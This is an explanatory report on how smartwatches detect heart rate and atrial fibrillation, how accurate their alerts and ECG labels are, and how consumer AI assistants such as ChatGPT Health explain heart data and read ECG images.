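# AI Assistants That Interpret Heart Signals for Consumers: Medical Accuracy, Warnings, Referral to Clinicians and Legal Responsibility

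## The heart signals people ask about and the tools that answer

A heart signal is a recording of the heart's rate, rhythm or electrical activity. Until recently, most people had these recordings made only in a clinic, where a doctor or nurse explained them. Watches and rings now make them at home, day and night, and AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot will explain the results to anyone who asks, so people can get both the recording and the explanation without a clinician.

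### Heart rate, heart rhythm and atrial fibrillation

Heart rate is the number of heartbeats per minute. In most resting adults it is between 60 and 100, though endurance athletes may have resting rates in the 40s. Exercise, fever, caffeine and anxiety all raise it and some common drugs lower it, so a single reading means little without knowing what the person was doing at the time.

Heart rhythm is the pattern of the beats and the electrical path behind them. The sinus node, a patch of cells in the upper right chamber, acts as the heart's pacemaker and starts each normal beat. The impulse spreads across the two upper chambers (the atria), pauses at a relay point, and then runs through the two lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump blood to the lungs and the body. Doctors call this pattern sinus rhythm. An arrhythmia is a heartbeat that is irregular, too fast or too slow because of a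 fault in the heart's electrical activity. Heart rate alone does not show whether the rhythm is normal, since a heart with a dangerous arrhythmia may beat 75 times a minute and a healthy heart can reach 150 on a treadmill.

Consumer devices mainly look for atrial fibrillation (AF), a common arrhythmia in which disorganised impulses make the atria quiver instead of contracting. Only some of these impulses reach the ventricles, so the pulse is irregular, with no repeating pattern. Blood can pool and clot in the quivering atria, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. AF raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Blood-thinning drugs prevent most of these strokes but cause serious bleeding in some patients, so doctors want a firm diagnosis before they prescribe them. AF can be hard to diagnose because many people with it feel nothing, and in many it comes and goes, so a brief recording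 at a clinic may show a normal rhythm. A device worn all week is more likely to record an episode.

### What an ECG and a pulse sensor record

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the skin. On a normal tracing, each beat leaves a small bump as the atria activate (the P wave), a tall spike as the ventricles activate (the QRS complex) and a rounder wave as they recover (the T wave). In AF, the P waves disappear and the spikes are unevenly spaced. The stretch between the spike and the T wave, called the ST segment, often shifts up or down during a heart attack, when a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood.

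For a hospital ECG, a technician places ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, and the machine derives 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. A watch typically has one electrode against the wrist and another that the wearer touches with a finger of the other hand. This gives a single lead, usually recorded for about 30 seconds. One lead is often enough to tell AF from sinus rhythm, but it is unreliable for detecting a heart attack, because the ST segment may shift only in the leads that face the injured muscle. A "sinus rhythm" result is therefore almost no help in judging whether someone with chest pain has a blocked artery. McClure (2026) warns in *The Apple Watch heart rate feature you probably didn't realize existed* that Apple's ECG feature evaluates rhythm and is not designed to detect heart attacks.

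Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which changes as each pulse of blood arrives. It runs in the background without any action from the wearer, so watches and rings use it to track heart rate all day. PPG detects blood reaching the wrist or finger, not the heart's electrical activity, so it can't show a P wave. Software can detect unusually uneven gaps between pulses, but an ECG is needed to determine whether AF is the cause.

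### How to measure whether a tool is right

Studies of these tools often use the same four measures. Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch that checks for AF, and 100 of them have it. The watch flags 90 of those 100, and it wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 people without AF.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
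| Specificity | The share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears | 9,801 of 9,900, or 99% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of positive results that are correct | 90 of 189, or 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of sensitivity and specificity | 94.5% |

A watch that correctly clears 99% of wearers without AF still gives more false alarms than true ones, because those wearers are so numerous. If 10,000 heart patients wore the same watch and 1,000 of them had AF, it would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 others, for a PPV of 91%. The PPV depends on how common AF is among the wearers, so an alert is much less likely to be correct for a healthy 25-year-old than for a 75-year-old with high blood pressure.

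Balanced accuracy addresses a different problem, which is that a program can have high accuracy without detecting any AF. A program that reported "no AF" for all 10,000 wearers would be right 99% of the time. Its sensitivity would be zero and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Rhythm detectors, wellness trackers and chat assistants

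A rhythm detector is fixed-purpose software, often in a watch, that sorts a heart signal into a few set categories, such as "AF" or "inconclusive". Researchers can therefore compare each result with a cardiologist's reading and compute the measures above.

A wellness tracker, such as an Oura ring, WHOOP band or Fitbit device, reports numbers and trends for resting heart rate, heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) and sleep. It often adds a recovery or fitness score that the maker calculates by its own method. A wearer can check the resting heart rate against an ECG, but the recovery score has no correct value because the maker invented the scale. The same watch may contain both a tracker and a rhythm detector, and the wearer may not notice which one produced a given screen.

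A chat assistant is a general-purpose product built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. It answers in free prose, and its answer to the same question can change from day to day, so its accuracy is much harder to measure than a detector's. Some assistants can now draw on a user's medical records and wearable data. Their makers describe them as aids to understanding, not as diagnostic tools, which affects whether regulators treat them as medical devices.

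### ChatGPT Health and its rivals

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, as a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI first released it to a small group from a waitlist, excluding users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By the general US launch on July 23, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million.

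Those totals cover all kinds of health questions, most of which don't involve the connected service. Even among early users who had the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, with permission. So a person who asks ChatGPT about a heart reading may be using a chat that can draw on years of pulse data or one that starts with only a typed sentence.

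The data mostly come through the phone's health store, which on an iPhone is Apple Health, where watches, rings and apps save their measurements. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, data from WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices reach ChatGPT this way, and some of their scores may not transfer or may differ from those in the device's own app. Records come from US hospitals, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health. The hospitals use record systems from Epic and Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

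It is less clear whether ChatGPT's connection to Apple Health includes ECGs. Apple Health can hold heart rate, ECGs and irregular rhythm notifications, and Apple's *Health app data Share with Provider FAQ* lists all three among the items a user can send to a healthcare organisation. OpenAI's descriptions of the connection mention sleep, activity and workouts, but not ECGs. Users can also upload a picture of an ECG to ChatGPT without connecting any health data.

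Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported on November 17 that ChatGPT Health still ran only on the web, iPhone and iPad, and only in the United States. A week later, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) announced the Android version, which reads data through Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the service remains open only to US adults. The same release brought it to OpenAI's desktop app and to Dots, an assistant that can send reminders and suggestions unprompted.

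Users can now receive an interpretation without asking a question. Since September 28, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, selecting a chart or record in the Health tab brings up a personalised explanation. ChatGPT may also send an update when its software detects a new trend in Apple Health data. Someone whose resting pulse has gradually risen could therefore first learn of it from ChatGPT, before noticing any symptom.

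The model behind the answers also keeps changing. At the July launch, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI moved the free plans to GPT-6 Luna and most paid ones to GPT-6 Sol. A study that tested "ChatGPT" in the spring therefore tested different software from what a reader would find in the autumn. As evidence of quality, OpenAI cites HealthBench, its own test, in which physicians write the criteria for grading each reply. These cover escalation, meaning whether the reply tells a user to contact a clinician or emergency services, and how soon. In its July announcement, OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of harder tasks, but it gave no scores and no separate results for heart questions.

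Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on March 12, 2026, for English-speaking adults in the United States. According to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), the tool can use data from more than 50 wearable devices, including those of Oura and Fitbit, and records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. The same article reports that Microsoft's consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day. OpenAI's figure is for people, not questions, so the two do not show which company has the larger audience. Amazon also has a health chatbot, which Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026) lists among Microsoft's competitors.

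Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the most explicit about heart data. Its *Use Claude with iOS apps* lists heart rate, resting heart rate and heart rate during each workout among the data Claude can take from Apple Health. Its *Use Claude with Android apps* includes a sample question about how the user's average resting heart rate has changed. The health data connections on iOS and Android are beta features for US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, who can also connect health records and laboratory results, according to Anthropic's announcement.

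### Four kinds of heart question

People bring these assistants questions of quite different difficulty, and skill at one says little about skill at another.

Some people ask what a condition is. The textbook answer to "What is atrial fibrillation?" is the same for everyone and requires no data from the user's body, and language models are trained on a great many textbooks.

Others ask what a number means: "My resting heart rate went from 58 to 71 this month. Is that bad?" An assistant can easily give general facts about resting heart rate, but explaining one person's change is harder. The rise could come from a cold, a new medicine, a break from training, a looser watch strap or an illness that needs treatment, and the assistant may know about none of these. Grading a person's heart health on such data is even riskier. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report*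 describes a Washington Post reporter who asked ChatGPT Health for a grade several times and got results from F to B.

A question about heart signals can require the assistant to explain an alert or to read a tracing. If the user types "my watch said possible AF", a rhythm detector has already interpreted the signal, and the assistant only has to explain the category and how often such alerts are wrong. If the user uploads a picture of the ECG, the assistant must find the P waves and judge the spacing of the spikes itself. This takes visual skill, and a model's fluent writing about AF isn't evidence that it has that skill.

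People also ask about symptoms, for example "My heart is racing and I feel faint. Should I go to hospital?" Answering means deciding how urgently the person needs care, often quickly and with little information. Doctors call this triage. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is advising more. An answer that describes the arrhythmia accurately can still do harm if it suggests waiting when the person needs urgent care.

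### From a watch alert to a chat answer

A hypothetical 58-year-old man wears a watch and has connected Apple Health to ChatGPT. One evening the watch notifies him that his heart has shown signs of an irregular rhythm that may be AF. Its PPG sensor had recorded his pulse while he sat still, and its rhythm detector had then compared the gaps between beats with a threshold the maker had set. That threshold determines how many cases the watch misses and how many false alarms it raises.

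He opens the watch's ECG app and holds a finger to the electrode. After 30 seconds the result is "inconclusive". Perhaps he moved, or his heart was beating too fast for the software to classify its rhythm. He now has two results, each from a different sensor and different software, and neither is a diagnosis.

So he types, "My watch says I might have AF but the ECG was inconclusive. Am I having a heart attack?" He is asking about both an alert and a possible emergency. ChatGPT may draw on his sleep, workouts and medication list. OpenAI warns that connected records can be out of date, so the list could include a drug he stopped taking last year. ChatGPT may not receive the ECG unless he uploads it. A good reply would explain that neither result can confirm or rule out a heart attack, and ask whether he has chest pain, breathlessness or faintness. If he does, it would send him to emergency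 services. Otherwise it would tell him to see a doctor soon for a proper ECG. A poor reply might reassure him because his average pulse is normal.

The reply may include a disclaimer that the product does not give medical advice or should not be relied on for diagnosis, which the man may or may not read. If he waits and has a stroke a week later, the watch maker, the AI company and the man will each have had some part in the delay. If he calls his doctor the next morning, that will be the first time anyone with medical training hears about his heart.

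## How watches detect heart rate and irregular rhythm, and how often they are wrong

A watch issues an irregular rhythm alert after a series of measurements, and an error at any step can cause a false alarm or hide a real arrhythmia. The watch's pulse sensor and ECG fail for different reasons, so a user can get a "possible AF" alert and then an "inconclusive" ECG on the same evening.

### From green light to an alert

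The PPG sensor on an Apple Watch shines green light into the skin. Blood absorbs green light, so less of it reflects back when a pulse arrives. Software cleans up the signal, marks each dip as a beat and measures the time between beats. Dividing 60 by the average time in seconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute.

Watches calculate irregularity separately from heart rate, using the same gaps between beats. Suppose Ana's gaps are 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds, and Ben's are 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 1.04. Their heart rates are almost the same, about 75 and 72 beats a minute, but Ana's successive gaps differ by about 0.02 seconds on average and Ben's by 0.30. A simple detector could set its cut-off between those two values. Apple keeps its formula private.

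According to *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection* (Apple, 2020), the watch records a tachogram, a plot of the time between heartbeats, every two to four hours if the wearer is still enough. If the software classes a tachogram as irregular, the watch takes readings more often, at least 15 minutes apart. It alerts the wearer only if five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. If two readings are regular before that point, the count starts over.

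Repeating the reading removes most random errors. Suppose 5% of a healthy person's readings come out irregular by chance. After one such reading, the probability that at least four of the next five are also irregular is about 3 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but often they aren't, because whatever caused one false reading may still be present an hour later.

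The rule also misses short episodes. Five readings at least 15 minutes apart take an hour or more, so a single 20-minute bout of AF will not normally trigger an alert, however good the sensor is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a version of this feature in July 2023. The clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm*, limits the feature to people aged 22 or over with no previous AF diagnosis. The feature is not meant to flag every episode, and the lack of an alert does not rule out disease. The FDA also agreed in advance that Apple could change the cut-off for an irregular reading and the number of readings an alert requires, as long as accuracy stayed equivalent. Accuracy figures from 2019 therefore apply to the 2019 software, and today's rule may differ in detail from the one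 Apple described in 2020.

### What happens in a 30-second ECG

The ECG runs only when the wearer starts it. The finger on the watch's crown completes a circuit from one arm to the other across the chest, and the watch records the voltage.

In outline, the software then checks whether the tracing is clean enough to use, whether the heart rate is within the range it can handle, and whether the rhythm fits one of its categories. If movement or a damp wrist has spoiled the signal, version 2 of Apple's app returns "poor recording". Version 1 has no such category and calls these tracings inconclusive. According to Apple, version 1 can check for AF between 50 and 120 beats per minute, and version 2 between 50 and 150.

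A usable tracing within those limits may get the label "sinus rhythm" or "AF". If neither fits, the result is "inconclusive", which can happen because of a pacemaker, a weak signal or an arrhythmia for which the app has no category. An assistant that receives only the word "inconclusive" can't tell a harmless cause from a serious one. A "sinus rhythm" result describes only the 30 seconds recorded.

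### What the sensors cannot detect

Neither sensor can detect a heart attack. PPG registers only the arrival of blood at the wrist, and a person with a blocked coronary artery may have a regular pulse. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (2026), a review of home heart recorders by Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, reports that no wearable has built-in software to interpret the ST segment, the part of an ECG that often shifts during a heart attack. The review also describes a way around the limits of a single lead, in which the wearer takes nine recordings in a row with the watch at different places on the body. The results compare well with a 12-lead ECG, but the three cardiologists doubt that many people could do this in an emergency outside hospital. Apple tells users to call the emergency services immediately for chest pain, pressure or tightness. It also says its ECG app cannot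 detect strokes, blood clots, high blood pressure or heart failure.

Software that looks for an uneven pulse also misses some arrhythmias. In typical atrial flutter, an impulse circles the right atrium at a steady rate, so the pulse may be quite regular. The ECG software also detects flutter poorly, because the characteristic waves are often small in the lead that a watch on the left wrist records. Stump and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 25% for automated detection of flutter.

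A heart tracing can be useful even when the software cannot interpret it. One patient used a handheld recorder during a sudden 15-minute attack of palpitations and sent the tracing to the Basel Wearable Clinic, an online service where specialists read such recordings. The heart rate was 248 beats per minute, too high for automatic analysis. A specialist identified a fast, regular arrhythmia and arranged a hospital study of the heart's electrical paths without further appointments.

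### Where the errors come from

Movement shifts the sensor against the skin and pushes blood around in the wrist, and both change the returning light much as a heartbeat would. A runner's steady footfall can even register as a pulse. A loose strap makes this worse, because the sensor slides and daylight leaks in. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that makers can use the watch's accelerometer, or motion sensor, to discard signals recorded during activity. Apple's alert software uses only readings taken while the wearer is still. Discarding these signals reduces false alarms, but the detector will miss an arrhythmia that appears only during exercise.

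Noise also affects a watch's ECG recordings, because its dry metal contacts pick up more interference than gelled hospital electrodes. In Apple's tests, sweat, arm movement and the position of the heart in some slim people all increased the number of unreadable tracings.

Skin tone matters for PPG because melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs green light. Apple says its watch compensates by adjusting the brightness of the lamps, the sensitivity of the light sensor and the sampling rate. The company analysed 1.3 million tachograms from 1,124 people and found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity across skin tones. Only about 55 of those people (nearly 5%) had the darkest skin type, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Chen and colleagues still list variation in skin tone among the weaknesses of PPG watches.

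Errors caused by extra beats are harder to fix with better engineering. Most people have occasional premature beats, often followed by a pause. These are usually harmless and are common in older adults, who are also the people most likely to have AF. On a PPG signal, a run of premature beats looks a lot like AF because the sensor can't show whether a P wave came before each beat. ECG software also misclassifies them. When Apple tested version 2 of its ECG app on people with frequent premature atrial beats, the software gave no classification for 19.8% of recordings and labelled 23.5% of the rest as AF, so nearly one in five of all recordings was wrongly labelled AF. The same calculation gives about one in eight for people with frequent premature ventricular beats.

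Stump and colleagues describe a case from their clinic in which a Samsung watch labelled a tracing "AF" in a person who had no symptoms. The wearer was unsure whether to believe it and sent the tracing in, and a specialist found sinus rhythm with one premature beat.

Finally, in Apple's tests, 94.8% of recordings with a heart rate outside 50 to 150 beats per minute got no classification. Untreated AF often makes the heart race, so a person may get no classification during a severe episode.

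### Heart rate variability and VO2 max

Heart rate variability and VO2 max look like measurements on a watch's screen, but both are estimates.

Heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, is usually some hundredths of a second. An ECG measures it best because each spike marks a precise moment. A watch times a pulse wave, which is rounder and takes slightly longer to travel down the arm on some beats than on others. The Apple Watch also takes a sample only every two to four hours, so a day's figure comes from a handful of readings. If the software misses one beat in a series with gaps of 0.8 seconds, it records a gap of 1.6 seconds, and this error, far larger than the natural variation, can badly distort the day's figure. Companies also use different formulas and measure at different times of day, so a ring and a watch may give quite different numbers for the same person even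 when both work properly.

VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise, expressed in millilitres per minute per kilogram of body weight. A laboratory measures it with a breathing mask while the person runs or cycles to exhaustion. A watch cannot measure oxygen use, so its software estimates VO2 max from speed, heart rate and personal details such as age and weight.

A simplified calculation shows how an error in maximum heart rate changes an estimate of VO2 max. A 40-year-old with a resting heart rate of 60 runs at 150 beats per minute, at a pace that uses about 35 units of oxygen. The common formula for maximum heart rate, 220 minus age, gives 180, so the runner has reached 75% of the range between rest and maximum. If oxygen use rises in step with heart rate, and the body uses 3.5 units at rest, VO2 max comes to about 45.5. But many people's true maximum differs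 from the formula by ten beats. If this runner's is 190, the same run gives a VO2 max of about 49, though the runner's fitness is the same. Drugs that slow the heart, such as beta blockers, add further error. Watch makers use more elaborate formulas, but they also have to infer oxygen use from heart rate.

### How accurate the ECG label is

Apple tested the first version of its ECG app on about 600 people, roughly half of whom had AF, and compared each result with a 12-lead ECG recorded at the same time. Sensitivity was 98.3% and specificity was 99.6%. A trial of version 2 with about 546 people found a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3%, according to Apple's *What is an ECG*.

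These figures leave out every recording the software could not classify. In the first trial, 485 of 602 pairs of tracings were classifiable. In the remaining pairs, about one in five, the watch's tracing or the hospital's was unreadable or fitted no category. This happened even though staff helped participants position the watch, told them to keep their arms still and let them practise.

How researchers count inconclusive recordings can greatly change the reported sensitivity. Suppose 100 people with atrial fibrillation (AF) each record an ECG, and 20 get "inconclusive", 78 get "AF" and 2 get "sinus rhythm". Among classifiable recordings, the sensitivity is 78 out of 80, or 97.5%. Among all 100 recordings, it is 78%, which is the chance that a wearer with AF will get an "AF" result from one recording.

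Consumer ECG devices appear less accurate in ordinary patients than in their makers' trials. Stump and colleagues report sensitivities from 58% to 85% and specificity as low as 69% for five devices in a real-world group. Between 17% and 26% of tracings were inconclusive, but cardiologists could interpret 95% of those, so the tracings usually contained information that the automatic analysis had failed to use.

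Several companies and research groups are trying to close that gap with software that reanalyses the same tracings. Stump and colleagues cite a program, usable with any device, that cut inconclusive results to between 1% and 4%, about the same rate as doctors. *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared software from PulseAI, a Belfast company, to analyse ECGs from compatible consumer wearables. In a prospective study, PulseAI's model produced 92% fewer inconclusive readings than Apple's algorithm and detected AF with higher sensitivity. If Apple's software left 20 tracings in 100 unclassified, this reduction would leave one or two. But fewer inconclusive results are an improvement only if the new labels are correct, and Yesil does not report a false alarm rate. PulseAI plans to build its analysis into other companies' wearables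 and into medical record systems. As a result, many users may never know which company's software read their tracing.

### What the large alert studies found

Three studies, each with well over 100,000 volunteers, tested PPG alerts in the general public. In the Apple Heart Study, people who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch enrolled through an app, and the watch checked their pulse in the background for a median of 117 days. Anyone who received an alert had a video consultation and was sent an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of 419,297 participants, 2,161 received an alert, and 450 of those returned a patch with usable data. The patches showed AF in 34% of those 450 people, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*.

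Age made a large difference to the number of alerts. They went to 3.2% of participants aged 65 or over, against 0.5% overall, as the *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) records. The Huawei and Fitbit studies had a similar design, and Chen and colleagues set the three side by side:

| Study | Participants | Average age | Received an alert | PPV |
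|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 419,297 | about 41 | 0.52% | 84% |
| Huawei Heart Study | 187,912 | about 35 | 0.23% | 91.6% |
| Fitbit Heart Study | 455,699 | about 47 | 1.0% | 98.2% |

The PPVs for Apple and Fitbit come from people who had already received one alert, were wearing a patch because of it, and then received another. In an Apple analysis of 226 people who wore a patch after a first alert, the patch found AF in 42%, a far higher share than among watch owners in general. During that week 57 of them had a new alert, and the patch showed AF in 45 (79%). Nearly all the others had a different arrhythmia that the researchers judged clinically relevant. Because AF was so common in this group, the 84% probably overstates how often a first alert is right. The 34% probably understates it, because AF comes and goes and may have stopped by the time the patch arrived. The PPV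 of a first alert in that study is likely to be somewhere between the two, but its exact value is unknown because only about a fifth of the people with alerts returned a usable patch.

None of these studies could measure sensitivity either, because people who received no alert did not get a patch, so their undetected AF was not counted. The FDA authorised Apple's alert feature even though the feature had missed its primary endpoint, according to Citeline's *FDA Explains Why It Approved Apple Watch's De Novo*.

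### Why the same alert can be 45% or 89% reliable

The volunteers in the three studies were mostly young. Stump and colleagues report that only between 1.8% and 12.1% were 65 or over. This matters because PPV is higher when AF is more common among the wearers. The table below shows how a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5% would perform in 100,000 people from a low-risk group and 100,000 from a high-risk group.

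| | 0.5% have AF | 5% have AF |
|---|---|---|
| People with AF | 500 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 4,000 |
| False alerts | about 498 | 475 |
| PPV | about 45% | about 89% |
| Missed cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of AF despite no alert | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

True alerts are ten times as common in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, while the number of false alerts hardly changes. An assistant that explains an alert without asking about age and medical history cannot tell which column applies to the wearer. Getting no alert is also less reassuring in the high-risk group, where a wearer who gets none is ten times as likely to have AF as a low-risk wearer who gets none.

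False alarms can be much more common in everyday use than the table suggests, because people take many readings and each one can be wrong. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* followed 3,820 people in Japan with high blood pressure who used an Omron home ECG monitor for three months. The device reported "possible AF" at least once for 1,700 of them. Doctors who examined the tracings confirmed AF in 220, or 13% of those with an alert. Close to 6% of participants had confirmed AF, similar to the right-hand column of the table, where the PPV is 89%. The PPV was much lower in this study because about 41% of the people without confirmed AF received at least one alert. The Omron monitor is a different device from a watch, so the 13% doesn't apply to Apple alerts, but the study shows that specificity measured in a single supervised test may not hold over months of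 home use.

The American and European guidelines that Stump and colleagues cite accept a diagnosis of AF from a watch's ECG only if a physician has reviewed the tracing, and doctors should not start blood thinners based on a PPG alert alone. False alerts also cause worry and extra appointments.

### What randomised trials have found

The large alert studies had no comparison group, so they could not show whether a watch finds AF that ordinary care would miss. The Dutch EQUAL trial had one. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), van Steijn, Blommestijn, Blok and colleagues randomly assigned 437 people to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. Participants were 65 or over, with a median age of 75, and had a raised risk of stroke but no known history of AF. Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 of the 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and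 in 5 of the 218 without one (2.3%), or about one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch.

Participants wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and recorded an ECG whenever they had symptoms or an alert. Two cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. More than half of the AF episodes in the watch group caused no symptoms, whereas every episode in the control group caused some. These results are good evidence for using a watch with a clinical team, but they provide little evidence about using one with a chatbot.

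In EQUAL, 37 people had at least one ECG initially labeled "AF", and 20 of them had AF, a PPV of 54% in a group where AF was common. The team had to correct the labels of the other 17, who made up about 9% of the 198 watch wearers without AF. Participants sent in a median of 21 tracings each. If each tracing from a healthy person has a 0.5% chance of a false AF label, the chance of at least one false label in 21 tracings is about 10%. This is close to the trial's 9% partly by chance, because errors cluster in people with frequent extra beats, but it suggests that a detector can be as specific as Apple reports and still mislabel many people over six months.

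Watches may be most useful to people who already know they have AF, and an "AF" label is much more likely to be true for them. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) describes a trial in patients who had undergone catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF. Those who recorded their own ECGs with an Apple Watch had their first recurrence detected after a median of 116 days, compared with 132 days for those receiving standard care. They also had a little under half the rate of unplanned hospital admissions.

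The newest results on missed episodes come from Find-AF 2 Watch, a German pilot study presented in October 2026. It tested how well the Apple Watch Series 10 and a PulseOn device detected atrial fibrillation (AF) in people who had recently had a stroke. Monitors under the skin also recorded the patients' hearts continuously, so the researchers could see what the wearables missed. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that detection depended largely on how long an episode lasted and how long the patient wore the device. Patients who recharged less frequently wore their device longer and had more of their AF detected. The study found no significant difference between the two devices, but with 155 patients enrolled and 60 randomised to a wearable, it could easily have missed one.

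### Whether finding more AF prevents strokes

Screening for atrial fibrillation (AF) is meant to prevent strokes, but evidence that watches do this is lacking. The EQUAL trial was too small to show whether they do, with two major cardiovascular events in each group. All its patients with newly found AF started blood thinners, but nobody yet knows whether people with brief, symptomless episodes benefit enough from these drugs to justify the risk of bleeding. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) describes the effect of wearables on strokes and deaths as inconsistent across trials, and suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may have the best balance of benefit and bleeding risk.

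Official advice differs as a result. In January 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on screening, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of AF screening in people aged 50 or over without symptoms, so it recommended neither for nor against it. European guidelines recommend screening people at high risk of stroke, including everyone aged 75 or over, but Michiel Winter, EQUAL's senior investigator, told TCTMD that they don't explain how to do it.

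The Heartline study was set up to test whether detecting AF with an Apple Watch reduces strokes. *The Heartline Experience* reports that the study enrolled more than 34,000 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them in a 3:1 ratio to a watch group or a control group without a watch. The investigators were due to present the results at a cardiology conference in March 2026. In October, Stump and colleagues still listed the study as unpublished, and knew of no published trial that had tested whether smartwatch detection of AF reduces strokes.

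## How accurately chat assistants read an ECG tracing

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, general-purpose chat assistants read pictures of ECGs poorly. In a comparison of six assistants, none found more than one of nine cases of AF. These tests used 12-lead ECGs, and there appears to be no published test of a chat assistant on tracings from a watch. A person whose watch returns "inconclusive" can still upload a picture of the tracing, and the assistant will usually name a rhythm and explain its choice fluently.

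### From picture to answer

Software called a vision encoder usually shrinks a large picture, divides it into small squares and converts each square into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square. The language model takes in these tokens with the user's typed question and writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time.

Small shifts in the waveform can be lost when an encoder shrinks the image of an ECG. On standard ECG paper, one millimetre across represents 40 milliseconds and one millimetre up represents 0.1 millivolts. If an encoder shrinks a ten-second strip, 250 millimetres wide, to 1,000 pixels, each millimetre takes up 4 pixels. Doctors diagnose first-degree AV block, a delay between the atria and the ventricles, when the time from the start of the P wave to the QRS spike exceeds 200 milliseconds. In the shrunken image, a normal time of 190 milliseconds differs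 from an abnormal one of 220 by only 3 pixels. An ST segment raised by 1 millimetre, which can be a sign of a heart attack, is only 4 pixels higher than normal. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, both differences are smaller than a single token, and the encoder may not preserve them.

Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, suggest that this compression is one reason assistants judge the width of the spike better than the shape of the ST segment. It can't be the only problem, because in AF the gaps between spikes are uneven, and two gaps that differ by 0.3 seconds would differ by 30 pixels in the same picture. Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, point to training as another likely cause. The public internet contains vast numbers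 of photographs but few ECG pictures with an expert's reading, so the encoders had little chance to learn which details matter.

An answer can still sound right because the language model has learned a lot about ECGs from text. A cardiologist checks an interval by counting squares on the paper, but a language model can write that an interval is 220 milliseconds without measuring anything, because many ECG reports contain sentences like that. It has also learned that missing P waves go with AF, so it can report that P waves are missing whether or not they are.

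Early results overstated how well chat assistants read ECG images. Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, reviewed studies up to April 2024 and reported that ChatGPT-4 interpreted 36 of 40 ECG cases correctly, compared with 31 for emergency physicians. But that test used written descriptions instead of images, as Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, so someone had already read the tracings and put the findings into words.

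### Six assistants and 70 hospital ECGs

Soubh and colleagues collected the ECGs of 70 consecutive patients on the heart rhythm ward of the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, in June 2025. They removed the ECG machine's interpretation and everything else except the tracing, and two cardiologists agreed on the correct reading. In July and August 2025, the researchers gave a picture of each tracing to ChatGPT 4 and 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Microsoft's Copilot. Each assistant answered the same nine questions per tracing about rhythm, conduction, premature beats, the ST segment and other features, for a total of 630 answers per assistant.

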